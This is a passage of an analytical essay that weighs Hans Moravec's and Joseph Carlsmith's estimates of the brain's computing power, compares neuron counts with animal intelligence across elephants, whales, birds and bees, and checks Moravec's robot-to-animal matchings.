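Carlsmith repeated Moravec's step from retina to brain with several ratios. Counting neurons gives the lowest, about 1,000, and counting synapses the highest, up to a million. Ratios of mass, volume and energy use fall in between. Multiplying Moravec's estimate for the retina, a billion calculations a second, by these ratios gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

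Artificial neural networks that predict the signals of ganglion cells give much higher figures. A network trained on salamander cells needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and one trained on primate cells needs about 10^8. At those rates, a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

These figures depend heavily on how the networks are used. Most of the salamander network's computation goes into processing the image, and all the cells share the result. If the network predicts the responses of 5 to 15 cells, as in a typical experiment, it needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. If it predicts 2,500, the computation per cell falls about two hundredfold. Carlsmith also compared the salamander network with EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. At ten photographs a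 second, EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, less than half of what the salamander network needs for 2,500 cells, and it takes in larger pictures. It seems unlikely that the retina's small part in vision requires more computation than recognising objects.

An estimate can also start from EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith supposed that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumed that the task uses 1 per cent of the capacity of the visual cortex, which holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. Recognition would then use 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions gave him results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

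Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than name objects. Its cells also respond to an animal's movements and to where the animal thinks it is. He compared the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a very cautious answer, such as a millionth, may make no sense.

Estimates based on other abilities are lower. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler considered a speech-recognition program that ran on 10^9 FLOP/s and came close to human accuracy. If recognising speech takes at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to at most 10^12 FLOP/s. If a translation program that needed 10^11 FLOP/s is matched with 1 per cent of the brain, the figure is 10^13 FLOP/s. These estimates also depend on what fraction of the brain a task uses, which nobody can measure.

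### Limits from energy and communication

The energy method sets a ceiling. By a result in physics called Landauer's principle, a device that erases one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

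20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most 7 × 10^21 operations a second. An ordinary operation on two eight-bit numbers produces one eight-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21. The multiplying circuits in today's chips erase about 500 bits per operation, which would lower it to 10^19.

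This ceiling isn't absolute, because a computer can in theory avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run every step backwards, and the principle then sets no minimum energy use. The brain doesn't seem to work this way. A typical pulse in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit. Carlsmith therefore thought the ceiling probably holds, but more because brain tissue is so far from the physical limit than because of the limit itself.

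AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain communicates internally in traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. If each synapse is a link, and each pulse that crosses a synapse counts as following that link, the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. If the brain has the same ratio, its computing power is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

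This is close to the top of the mechanistic range, but it isn't independent evidence. The number of links followed is the number of pulses reaching synapses, so the calculation repeats the mechanistic one, assuming 500 to 600 operations per pulse. That figure comes from the design of supercomputers, and nothing about neurons supports it.

Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single V100, a chip that can do 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The chip moves ten times as much within itself and 300 times as much to other chips. If computing power rises with communication, the brain's computing power is equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory gives a higher figure. At one byte per synapse, holding what the brain stores would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips,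 which together could do 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates closely and gave them little weight. He called his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. His training was in philosophy, and he had not tried to consult a representative sample of experts. He suspected that those who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Even so, he found the reasons for going below the mechanistic range more persuasive than the reasons for going above it. One reason for going lower is that neurons duplicate much of one another's work. By one estimate, about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, in which case a program that simulates every cell does far more computation than it needs to.

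### How much does one neuron do?

The strongest evidence for a higher figure comes from single neurons. The simplest models treat a neuron as a switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. But most inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body, and dendrites can also produce pulses. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced pulses five to ten times as often as the cell body. A branch may therefore combine its own inputs before passing anything on, which would make the neuron more like a small network of switches.

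Modelling a neuron's branches separately need not take much more computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation and each threshold takes ten. Treating the neuron as a single switch then takes 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total to 1,120. The branches form a tree, which can't have more branching points than inputs, so on these assumptions the number of operations can't rise more than about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the program does work at a synapse only when a pulse arrives, because checking 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could then multiply the number of operations by roughly 100 or 1,000.

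Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron in the cortex. The model received random patterns of input at its synapses, and the networks had to predict its voltage and pulses millisecond by millisecond. In a 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that an accurate imitation required a network seven layers deep, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the model's voltage.

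Two comparisons suggest that the network had to be large because the cell is complicated. In an earlier version of the study, Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network with a single unit could imitate a neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires. They also removed the currents through the pyramidal cell's NMDA receptors, which are synaptic receptors whose effect depends on the surrounding voltage. A network with only one hidden layer could then imitate the cell.

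Imitating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones, according to *In the Spotlight* from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre. The number of operations grows by a much larger factor, because each artificial neuron combines many inputs over a stretch of recent time and repeats this every millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that the network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, over a million times as much as the model that takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. At that rate, imitating 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

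This figure does not measure how much computing neurons do. If the brain carried out 2 × 10^21 ordinary eight-bit operations a second, it would erase at least 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second, more than twice as many as 20 watts allows. Real neurons must get their results in some way that uses less energy.

Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that the size of their network is only an upper limit on the computing needed to imitate the cell. Theirs was the smallest network they found that was accurate enough, and they made their data available so that others could look for smaller ones. In their tests, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it was trained to imitate. So two programs with nearly the same output can need very different amounts of computing, and there is no reason to think that the faster one is the fastest possible.

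The target may also have been stricter than necessary. The network had to get the voltage and the timing of each pulse right, but the rest of the brain may respond only to how often the cell fires. ELSC leaves open which of the cell's abilities the brain uses. A system that is hard to predict also isn't necessarily a powerful computer. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

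Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living pyramidal neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than the simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

The result could also be too low. The experiment imitated a model of a neuron, and the model may leave out things that matter in a living one. It also didn't include learning.

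### Simulating a brain or matching what it does

Some of these estimates are for a program that copies the brain's workings, and others are for a program that does the same tasks by any means. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy the brain at several levels of detail. A simulation that treats neurons in groups would take 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that follows each neuron's pulses would take 10^18. Tracking the metabolome, the chemicals involved in the cells' reactions, would take 10^25, and following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, attendees put the detail needed somewhere between individual pulses and the metabolome. Carlsmith warns that people who attend such a workshop are not a typical group. He also found that the figure of 10^18 was inconsistent with the method used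 for the other levels, which would give 10^19.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it would be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998, from the retina | 10^14 | Matching performance |
| Sandberg, 1998, from connections between groups of cortical cells | 10^16 | Matching performance, if these connections do the important work |
| Bostrom, 1998, from signals at synapses | 10^17 | Matching performance, if these signals do the important work |
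| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, groups of neurons | 10^15 | Simulation at that level |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, pulses of single neurons | 10^18 | Simulation at that level |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, metabolome | 10^25 | Simulation at that level |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, single molecules | 10^43 | Simulation at that level |
| Carlsmith, 2020, mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | Matching performance with a fairly brain-like program |
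| Carlsmith, 2020, from vision programs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Matching performance |
| Carlsmith, 2020, from energy | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | A ceiling on what matching performance should need |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Matching performance, if brains are balanced like supercomputers |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 | Imitating every neuron's voltage and pulses |

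Most estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance lie between 10^13 and 10^17. The much larger figures are for simulating the brain, and they grow with the amount of detail included. The computing power needed for a simulation detailed enough to behave like the brain is also enough to match its performance, but it may be vastly more than necessary.

Computers show how large the excess can be. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip does 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The 6502 is a simple processor that runs at about one million cycles a second. When programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a machine with roughly a thousand times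 its clock speed, the simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original.

Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. Researchers think electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body calculate logarithms and multiply. Simulating those processes takes a great deal of computing, but a program that only had to warn of a collision could do the same arithmetic in a few steps.

A copy of the brain's workings can also be too simple. If it leaves out a process that matters, it won't perform like a brain, however fast it runs. Neuroscientists often can't tell which processes matter, because they don't know what task most circuits perform.

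### Does the brain have one speed?

Some people therefore doubt that the brain has a speed in operations per second at all. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, doesn't think there is a single correct description of the brain's computations. Describing the brain in terms of molecules, neurons or groups of neurons gives a different number each time. With a computer chip, by contrast, the designers decided what counts as an operation.

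Carlsmith largely accepts this. He found no agreed meaning for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. It could mean the computing power needed to run a program that works in a brain-like way, but then someone has to decide how brain-like the program must be. A program might divide its work between two hemispheres as the brain does and do everything else quite differently, and there is no obvious point at which a program stops being brain-like enough. The equivalent could instead mean the computing power needed to run a program that people are likely to find. That figure matters more for forecasting, but it depends on the skill of engineers as well as on the brain.

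He replies that one can still ask whether a given speed is sufficient, as long as one names the tasks and the standard of success. His examples include reading a description of a difficult software problem and writing a working solution within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average reviewer would. Whether any program running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do these things has a definite answer, which doesn't depend on what counts as an operation in the brain.

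I think this reply works, but it gives up the idea of a single value, since any speed above a sufficient one is also sufficient. The only unique number is the smallest sufficient speed, which depends on the best program anyone could ever write. Moravec defined his ratings in terms of this minimum, but none of the four methods measures it. Christiano expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources, a claim Carlsmith did not investigate. If Christiano is right, the minimum for the full range of human abilities can't be far below what the brain does.

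## Do animals with larger nervous systems think better?

Moravec's scale is based on his assumption that animals with more nervous tissue are more capable. Biologists can test this on animals alone, by comparing their brains with their behavior in experiments and in the wild. The assumption holds moderately well among close relatives, such as monkeys and apes, but poorly between distant ones, such as apes and crows.

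### Moravec's survey

Moravec began his 1976 essay with examples of intelligent animals to show that evolution had produced intelligence several times from different starting points, so building it might be easier than people thought. The octopus was his most distant example, since its last common ancestor with us was something like a hydra, with a simple net of nerves and no brain. In a film he described, an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl and retreats several times, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. He wrote that crows can take in up to seven objects at a glance without counting, while people can take in only three or four. He also wrote that working elephants in India learn 500 commands, and that some muffle their bells with mud before stealing bananas at night.

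If more brain tissue means more ability, killer whales and elephants should be cleverer than people. In the survey, Moravec put the killer whale's brain at seven times the size of ours and the elephant's at six times. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) lowered these ratios to five and three.

Moravec wrote that modern man is "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet", and owes his position to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Culture surely matters, but his evidence about whales and elephants came largely from films and anecdotes, which can't show whether either animal is individually cleverer than a person.

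Moravec also proposed a rule of thumb that animals close to human intelligence have about a hundred billion neurons, while a million produce the "fast and interesting, but stereotyped" behaviour of a bee. Two of his own examples, the octopus and the raven, break this rule. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, 200 times fewer than a hundred billion, and a raven has about two billion, 50 times fewer.

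Estimating computing power from brain volume, as Moravec did in the 1990s, doesn't solve the problem. If a human brain has the computing power of 100 million MIPS, an elephant's has about 300 million, a chimpanzee's 25 million, a raven's 1 million and a honeybee's about 70 MIPS.

### Mass, proportion and neurons

Dividing brain mass by body mass removes the elephant's lead but puts the marmoset ahead of humans. According to BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?*, a marmoset's brain makes up about 2.7 per cent of its body mass and a human's 2.0 per cent, though few people consider marmosets especially intelligent, even compared with other monkeys.

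In the 1970s Harry Jerison introduced a correction for body mass, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected in a mammal of the same body mass. Humans have the highest EQ, at 7 or 8. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible.

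The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel prefers to count neurons. She and Roberto Lent developed a method that turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei, mark those of neurons with an antibody, and count the nuclei in a few small samples under a microscope. Most of the figures below come from such counts. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex.

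| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Raven | about 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | about 1 mg | just under 1 million | has neither |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in its cerebellum. Its cortex weighs twice as much as ours and holds a third as many neurons. Counting cortical neurons alone puts humans first with 16 billion, then gorillas and orangutans with about 9 billion, chimpanzees with 8 billion and elephants with 5.6 billion. Macaques and baboons have between 1 and 3 billion. This is close to how most people would rank these animals by intelligence.

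The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to ability. Elephants have three times as many of these neurons as humans. After the count, she used the cortex alone. That may well be the right choice, but the elephant isn't an independent test of a measure chosen after its neurons were counted. The count also came from doubling the figure for half of one male's brain.

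Whales offer a more independent test, but their neuron counts are disputed. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated that they have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That is almost twice the human number by their count. If they are right, the number of cortical neurons fails as a measure of thinking ability in the same way that brain mass does.

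Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think such figures are far too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, a quarter of an earlier estimate for the species, and expect a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion. They blame the earlier method of counting cells in small areas of thin slices. The previous minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain this way.

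A small sample can't fully explain the difference. A random sample of 200 cells should be off by about 7 per cent, but the pilot whale estimates differ from the new prediction by a factor of twelve. Either the earlier samples came from unusually dense places or one of the methods miscounts neurons. The lower figure is more plausible, because it fits the pattern in the whale's hoofed relatives and because the two methods give similar counts of the other cells in the minke whale's cortex. Still, it comes from one animal, and the team includes Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis the higher figure would refute. Nobody in the dispute has yet reported a count of a pilot whale's brain by the newer method.

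Birds are the strongest evidence against judging brains by mass or volume. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids (the crow family) and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has a brain the size of a walnut but more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, whose brain is the size of a lemon.

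### How closely does ability follow?

To compare abilities across species, researchers need a test that very different animals can take. In one such test, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube, which the experimenter then replaces with a transparent one. The animal passes the trial if it goes around to one of the ends and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

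In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published results from tests of self-control in 36 species. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of success, and brain size relative to the body had no significant effect across the whole group. But 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the tube test to 25 more birds, with ten trials each. The ravens passed every trial, as the chimpanzees had, although their own brains are about a twenty-fifth of the size. Jackdaws, with brains of 5 cubic centimetres, passed 97 per cent of trials, while gorillas, with brains of 490 cubic centimetres, had passed 94 per cent. Coyotes had scored 95 per cent and domestic dogs 79 per cent, although their brains differ in volume by only about 2 per cent.

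Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) found in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* that great tits pass 80 per cent of self-control trials, though their brains are a thousandth the volume of a chimpanzee's. Brain size is therefore a poor guide to self-control across distantly related species. However, among the ten bird species with comparable data, Kabadayi and colleagues found that species with larger brains tended to score better.

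Ravens and chimpanzees both score 100 per cent on the tube test, so it can't show which of them has more self-control. Scores also depend on experience. Kabadayi's birds had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young. In the earlier study, four of the bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent wall is.

In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) counted neurons in 111 bird species and compared the counts with more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more often. Neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in learning and problem solving, were a weaker predictor. The relation held after allowing for body mass and shared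 ancestry. Ancestry matters because related species, such as crows, resemble one another in many ways besides their neuron counts.

The advantage of a larger brain does not extend to every ability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, a 2024 study, reports tests of 203 birds from 15 songbird species. The species with larger brains were better at getting food out of puzzle devices, but no better at learning which signal meant food, at relearning when the signals changed, or at self-control.

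Of the measures compared here, the number of cortical or pallial neurons has the best support, mainly because it explains why small-brained crows and parrots do so well, but it's still a loose guide. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) consider the correlation too noisy for inferring an animal's behaviour from its neuron count, and few studies have measured both properly. No single correlation figure covers all species and abilities. In humans, a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

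### What the extra neurons do

Body size complicates all these comparisons. Caspar and colleagues calculated that it explains about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, about 90 per cent among primates and 60 among birds. Humans and ravens each have roughly the number expected for an animal of their size in their own branch of the family tree. Male southern elephant seals are far larger than females, and their brains weigh about 1,430 grams, compared with about 900 for females. This suggests that many neurons serve the needs of a larger body, whatever else they do.

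A larger animal has more muscle to control, and often larger eyes with more light sensors. It also needs thicker nerve fibres to carry signals over longer distances without delay. In their 2009 review "Are Bigger Brains Better?", Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that much of the additional nervous tissue in larger animals repeats circuits that smaller animals already have. Repetition makes the senses finer and movements more precise, and provides more storage, but they doubted that it often produces a new kind of behaviour.

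Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's enormous cerebellum developed to control its trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction. That would explain why the elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum without a matching advantage in reasoning. Moravec's scale gives a cubic centimetre of brain tissue the same rating whether it is used to control a trunk or to solve a puzzle.

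Finer senses are an ability too, and Moravec cared about seeing and moving at least as much as about reasoning. For his purposes, a brain that controls a larger and more complicated body may deserve a higher rating, but it isn't necessarily better at everything else.

### What a million neurons can do

Chittka and Niven relied heavily on studies of insects. Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* lists some of the abilities they found in studies of honeybees, including counting, sorting pictures into categories and recognising whether two things are the same. These abilities don't look like the stereotyped behaviour that Moravec expected from a million neurons.

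In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested whether bees could learn the idea of sameness. In a Y-shaped maze, a bee saw a colour at the entrance, then chose between two arms, one of which carried the same colour and led to sugar solution. Once the bees had learned to choose the matching arm, the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, which the bees had never had to match. They still chose the matching arm well above chance. Bees that had learned with smells also transferred the rule to colours. Others learned the opposite rule, to choose the arm that differed from what they had met at the entrance.

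A person would probably solve this by thinking "pick the same one", but a bee may not need anything so abstract. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a simple network modelled on part of the bee's brain, in which cells respond more weakly to something they have just responded to. The network learned to approach or avoid whatever produced the weaker response, and this was enough for it to apply the rule to new stimuli. The bee's ability is real, but it may need only a small circuit of the right kind, even though the task seems to require a large brain.

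In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues tested whether bumblebees could learn from each other how to open a box that took two steps. A bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one, and only the second step gave access to sugar. Colonies left with the box for 12 or 24 days never opened it. The researchers could teach a few bees only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. They then paired each of 15 untrained bees with a trained one, and five learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first. Bees can therefore learn a skill by watching others, even when none of them discovered it alone. Many researchers had thought only people could do this.

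These experiments show that an animal can pass a test for an impressive-sounding ability with far fewer neurons than a large-brained animal has. They don't show that a bee is the equal of a raven or a chimpanzee, because each experiment tests one skill after many visits and gives little evidence of how many skills an animal can combine.

### Is the wiring enough?

If the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number, a complete map of the connections, called a connectome, might let someone reproduce an animal's behaviour. Biologists have had one for the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986.

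The map shows which neurons touch each other, but not how strong each connection is, and often not whether a signal makes the next cell more or less active. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured these effects directly in living worms by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded. They covered more than 23,000 pairs, and the responses often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemical messengers that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to, so the wiring diagram leaves out part of the worm's signalling.

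In 2024, 38 years after the map, a team led by researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence got further by adding other data. Their model, BAAIWorm, has 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, and a soft simulated body with muscles. They adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model reproduces one behaviour, wriggling towards food in a zigzag much as a real worm does.

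Research on flies has progressed faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to build a working model of the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical signal determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

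When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend a fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Activating bitter-sensing neurons as well suppressed this response. Stimulating the model's antennal touch sensors activated the circuit that real flies use to groom their antennae. The researchers then activated some of the predicted neurons in living flies, and most of the predictions they tested were correct, even though the model treats all neurons alike and adjusts only one overall setting for the strength of synapses.

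The researchers could run the model on a laptop. If each neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, as in the model of a firing neuron mentioned earlier, 139,000 neurons need about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Passing one pulse a second across every synapse adds only a few per cent. Moravec's rate per neuron would give 139 MIPS. A laptop can supply either, so a lack of computing power isn't what prevents people from simulating a complete fly.

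However, the model leaves out a great deal, including hunger, learning and slow chemical messengers. Its neurons are silent until someone activates them. It also lacks a body, so "feeding" means that the right motor neurons fire. A real fly extends its proboscis, tastes what it touches and changes what it does next.

In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical simulation of a fruit fly's body, including the forces of the air on its wings. Artificial neural networks, trained by trial and error to imitate the recorded movements of real flies, make it walk and fly realistically. They do this without using the fly's connectome, which supports Moravec's view that a program can match behaviour without copying cells.

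Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024 for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They fixed the network's connections according to the map, then trained it to detect motion in video, letting the training set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The training used no recordings of neural activity, yet the network's cells responded much like the real ones had in 26 earlier experiments. The wiring provided only part of what the model needed, and much of the rest came from knowing the circuit's task. Biologists knew that task from decades of studying motion vision in flies, but for much of the fly's brain, and nearly all of ours, they can't yet specify the task well enough to train a network on it.

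## Do robots behave like the animals their computers are matched with?

Moravec matched real robots with animals whose nervous systems he rated at about the same speed as the robots' computers, and argued that each robot behaved like its matching animal. He then used the upper part of his scale to predict what later robots would do.

In the table below, the housefly comes from Moravec's 1998 paper, the slug and the corridor robots from his paper *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, and the predictions from his 2003 article.

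| Speed in MIPS | Animal | Robot | Date built or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slug | Stanford Cart | 1980 |
| 10 | Tiniest fish, or a middling insect | Robots that mapped office corridors | Early 1990s |
| 100 | Housefly | Navlab, a self-driving van | Mid-1990s |
| 1,000 | Guppy | Robots that map rooms in three dimensions | 2000 in the laboratory, at work before 2013 |
| 10,000 | Lizard | "Universal" robot for simple chores | 2020 |
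| 300,000 | Mouse | Robot that learns from reward and punishment | About 2033 |
| 10 million | Monkey | Robot that rehearses tasks in a simulation | About 2043 |
| 100 to 300 million | Human | Robot that reasons abstractly | About 2053 |

Moravec also ranked two older robots that had no computer. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built "tortoises" with a light sensor and two vacuum tubes, which moved around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge. Moravec compared them with bacteria. The Hopkins Beast of the early 1960s, controlled by several dozen transistors, patrolled corridors by sonar and felt for wall sockets to plug itself into. Moravec compared it with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that hunts bacteria.

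Moravec changed his ratings and dates over the years. In 1991 he thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot the brain power of a reptile, some time between 2000 and 2010. By 2000 he matched that speed with only a guppy, and put the lizard at 5,000 MIPS and 2010. In 2003 he moved the lizard to 10,000 MIPS and 2020. From the lizard up, each of the 2003 ratings is about thirty times the one before, with roughly a decade between them. This even spacing suggests that he laid out his generations of robots first and then found an animal for each.

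### Weighing the animals

In 2003 Moravec proposed rating an animal at 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, but his own ratings don't always follow this rule.

| Animal | Brain in grams | MIPS by the rule | MIPS in his 2003 ranking | Ranking ÷ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mouse | about 0.4 | 20,000 | 300,000 | 15 |
| Macaque | about 90 | 4.5 million | 10 million | 2 |
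| Human | 1,500 | 75 million | 100 million for the brain, 300 million for a robot | 1.3 or 4 |

Moravec's ratings for the guppy and the monkey are close enough for a method of this kind. His rating for the mouse is much too high, since 300,000 MIPS corresponds to six grams of brain, about three times what a rat has. Even the 100,000 MIPS he used in 2000 is five times too high. With the correct brain weight, mice rank just above lizards, so mouse-like robots should have followed lizard-like robots after about one doubling of computing power instead of five. The 300 million MIPS for a humanlike robot corresponds to a six-kilogram brain, heavier than an elephant's.

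Moravec rated the housefly at 100 MIPS by counting its neurons, about 100,000 of them, at 1,000 instructions a second each. By weight, 100 MIPS would take two milligrams of tissue, or two honeybee brains. One bee brain is therefore worth 50 MIPS by weight, but nearly 1,000 by neurons. Navlab's computer, at 100 MIPS, had either twice the power of a bee's brain or about a tenth of it, depending on the method.

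### What counted as a match

Moravec based his ratings for animals on the retina. He didn't test an animal and a robot on the same task, and the similarities he described are informal.

Moravec's most specific comparison is with insects. Factory robots with 10 MIPS could track a few hand-picked landmarks on each stretch of a route, but a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor confused them. Moravec likened them to ants that lose a scent trail and moths that circle a streetlight. Insects do fail in these ways, but the examples are a poor sample of what insects do. In 1998 he wrote that insect nervous systems seem to be hardwired from birth, and he reserved learning for the mouselike robots he predicted for the 2030s. Yet bees can learn rules and copy skills from one another.

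In 2003 Moravec thought robot soccer was probably the best example of coordinated insectlike behaviour. At the first RoboCup tournament in 1997, finding the ball and pushing it was an achievement. A few years later the best teams were blocking and passing. The organisers had made seeing easy for the robots by using a plain green field and a bright orange ball.

Nearly all the comparisons involve navigating or following something. A housefly also finds food, dodges a hand, mates and lays eggs, and its body heals small injuries. Grey Walter's tortoises could recharge their own batteries, the equivalent of feeding. In 1995 one of the Navlab vans steered itself for more than 95 per cent of a drive across the United States, which no fly could do, but it did little besides follow roads.

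Moravec's robots also had to be more reliable than insects. Customers wanted six months without a mishap and sent back machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Insects take lethal risks all the time. A robot that was only as reliable as an insect would have been useless in a warehouse, so a fair comparison might have favoured the robots on this point.

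Moravec had better evidence than his animal comparisons. In 1998 he listed what vision programs could do in real time at different computer speeds. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 it could follow a complicated grey patch, as a cruise missile does, and at 100 it could follow a road. At 1,000 MIPS it could roughly perceive a room in three dimensions. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in a jumble, because programs already did this in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and a machine a thousand times faster would need under four seconds. The list supports the claim that speed limited robot vision, at least with the methods of the time.

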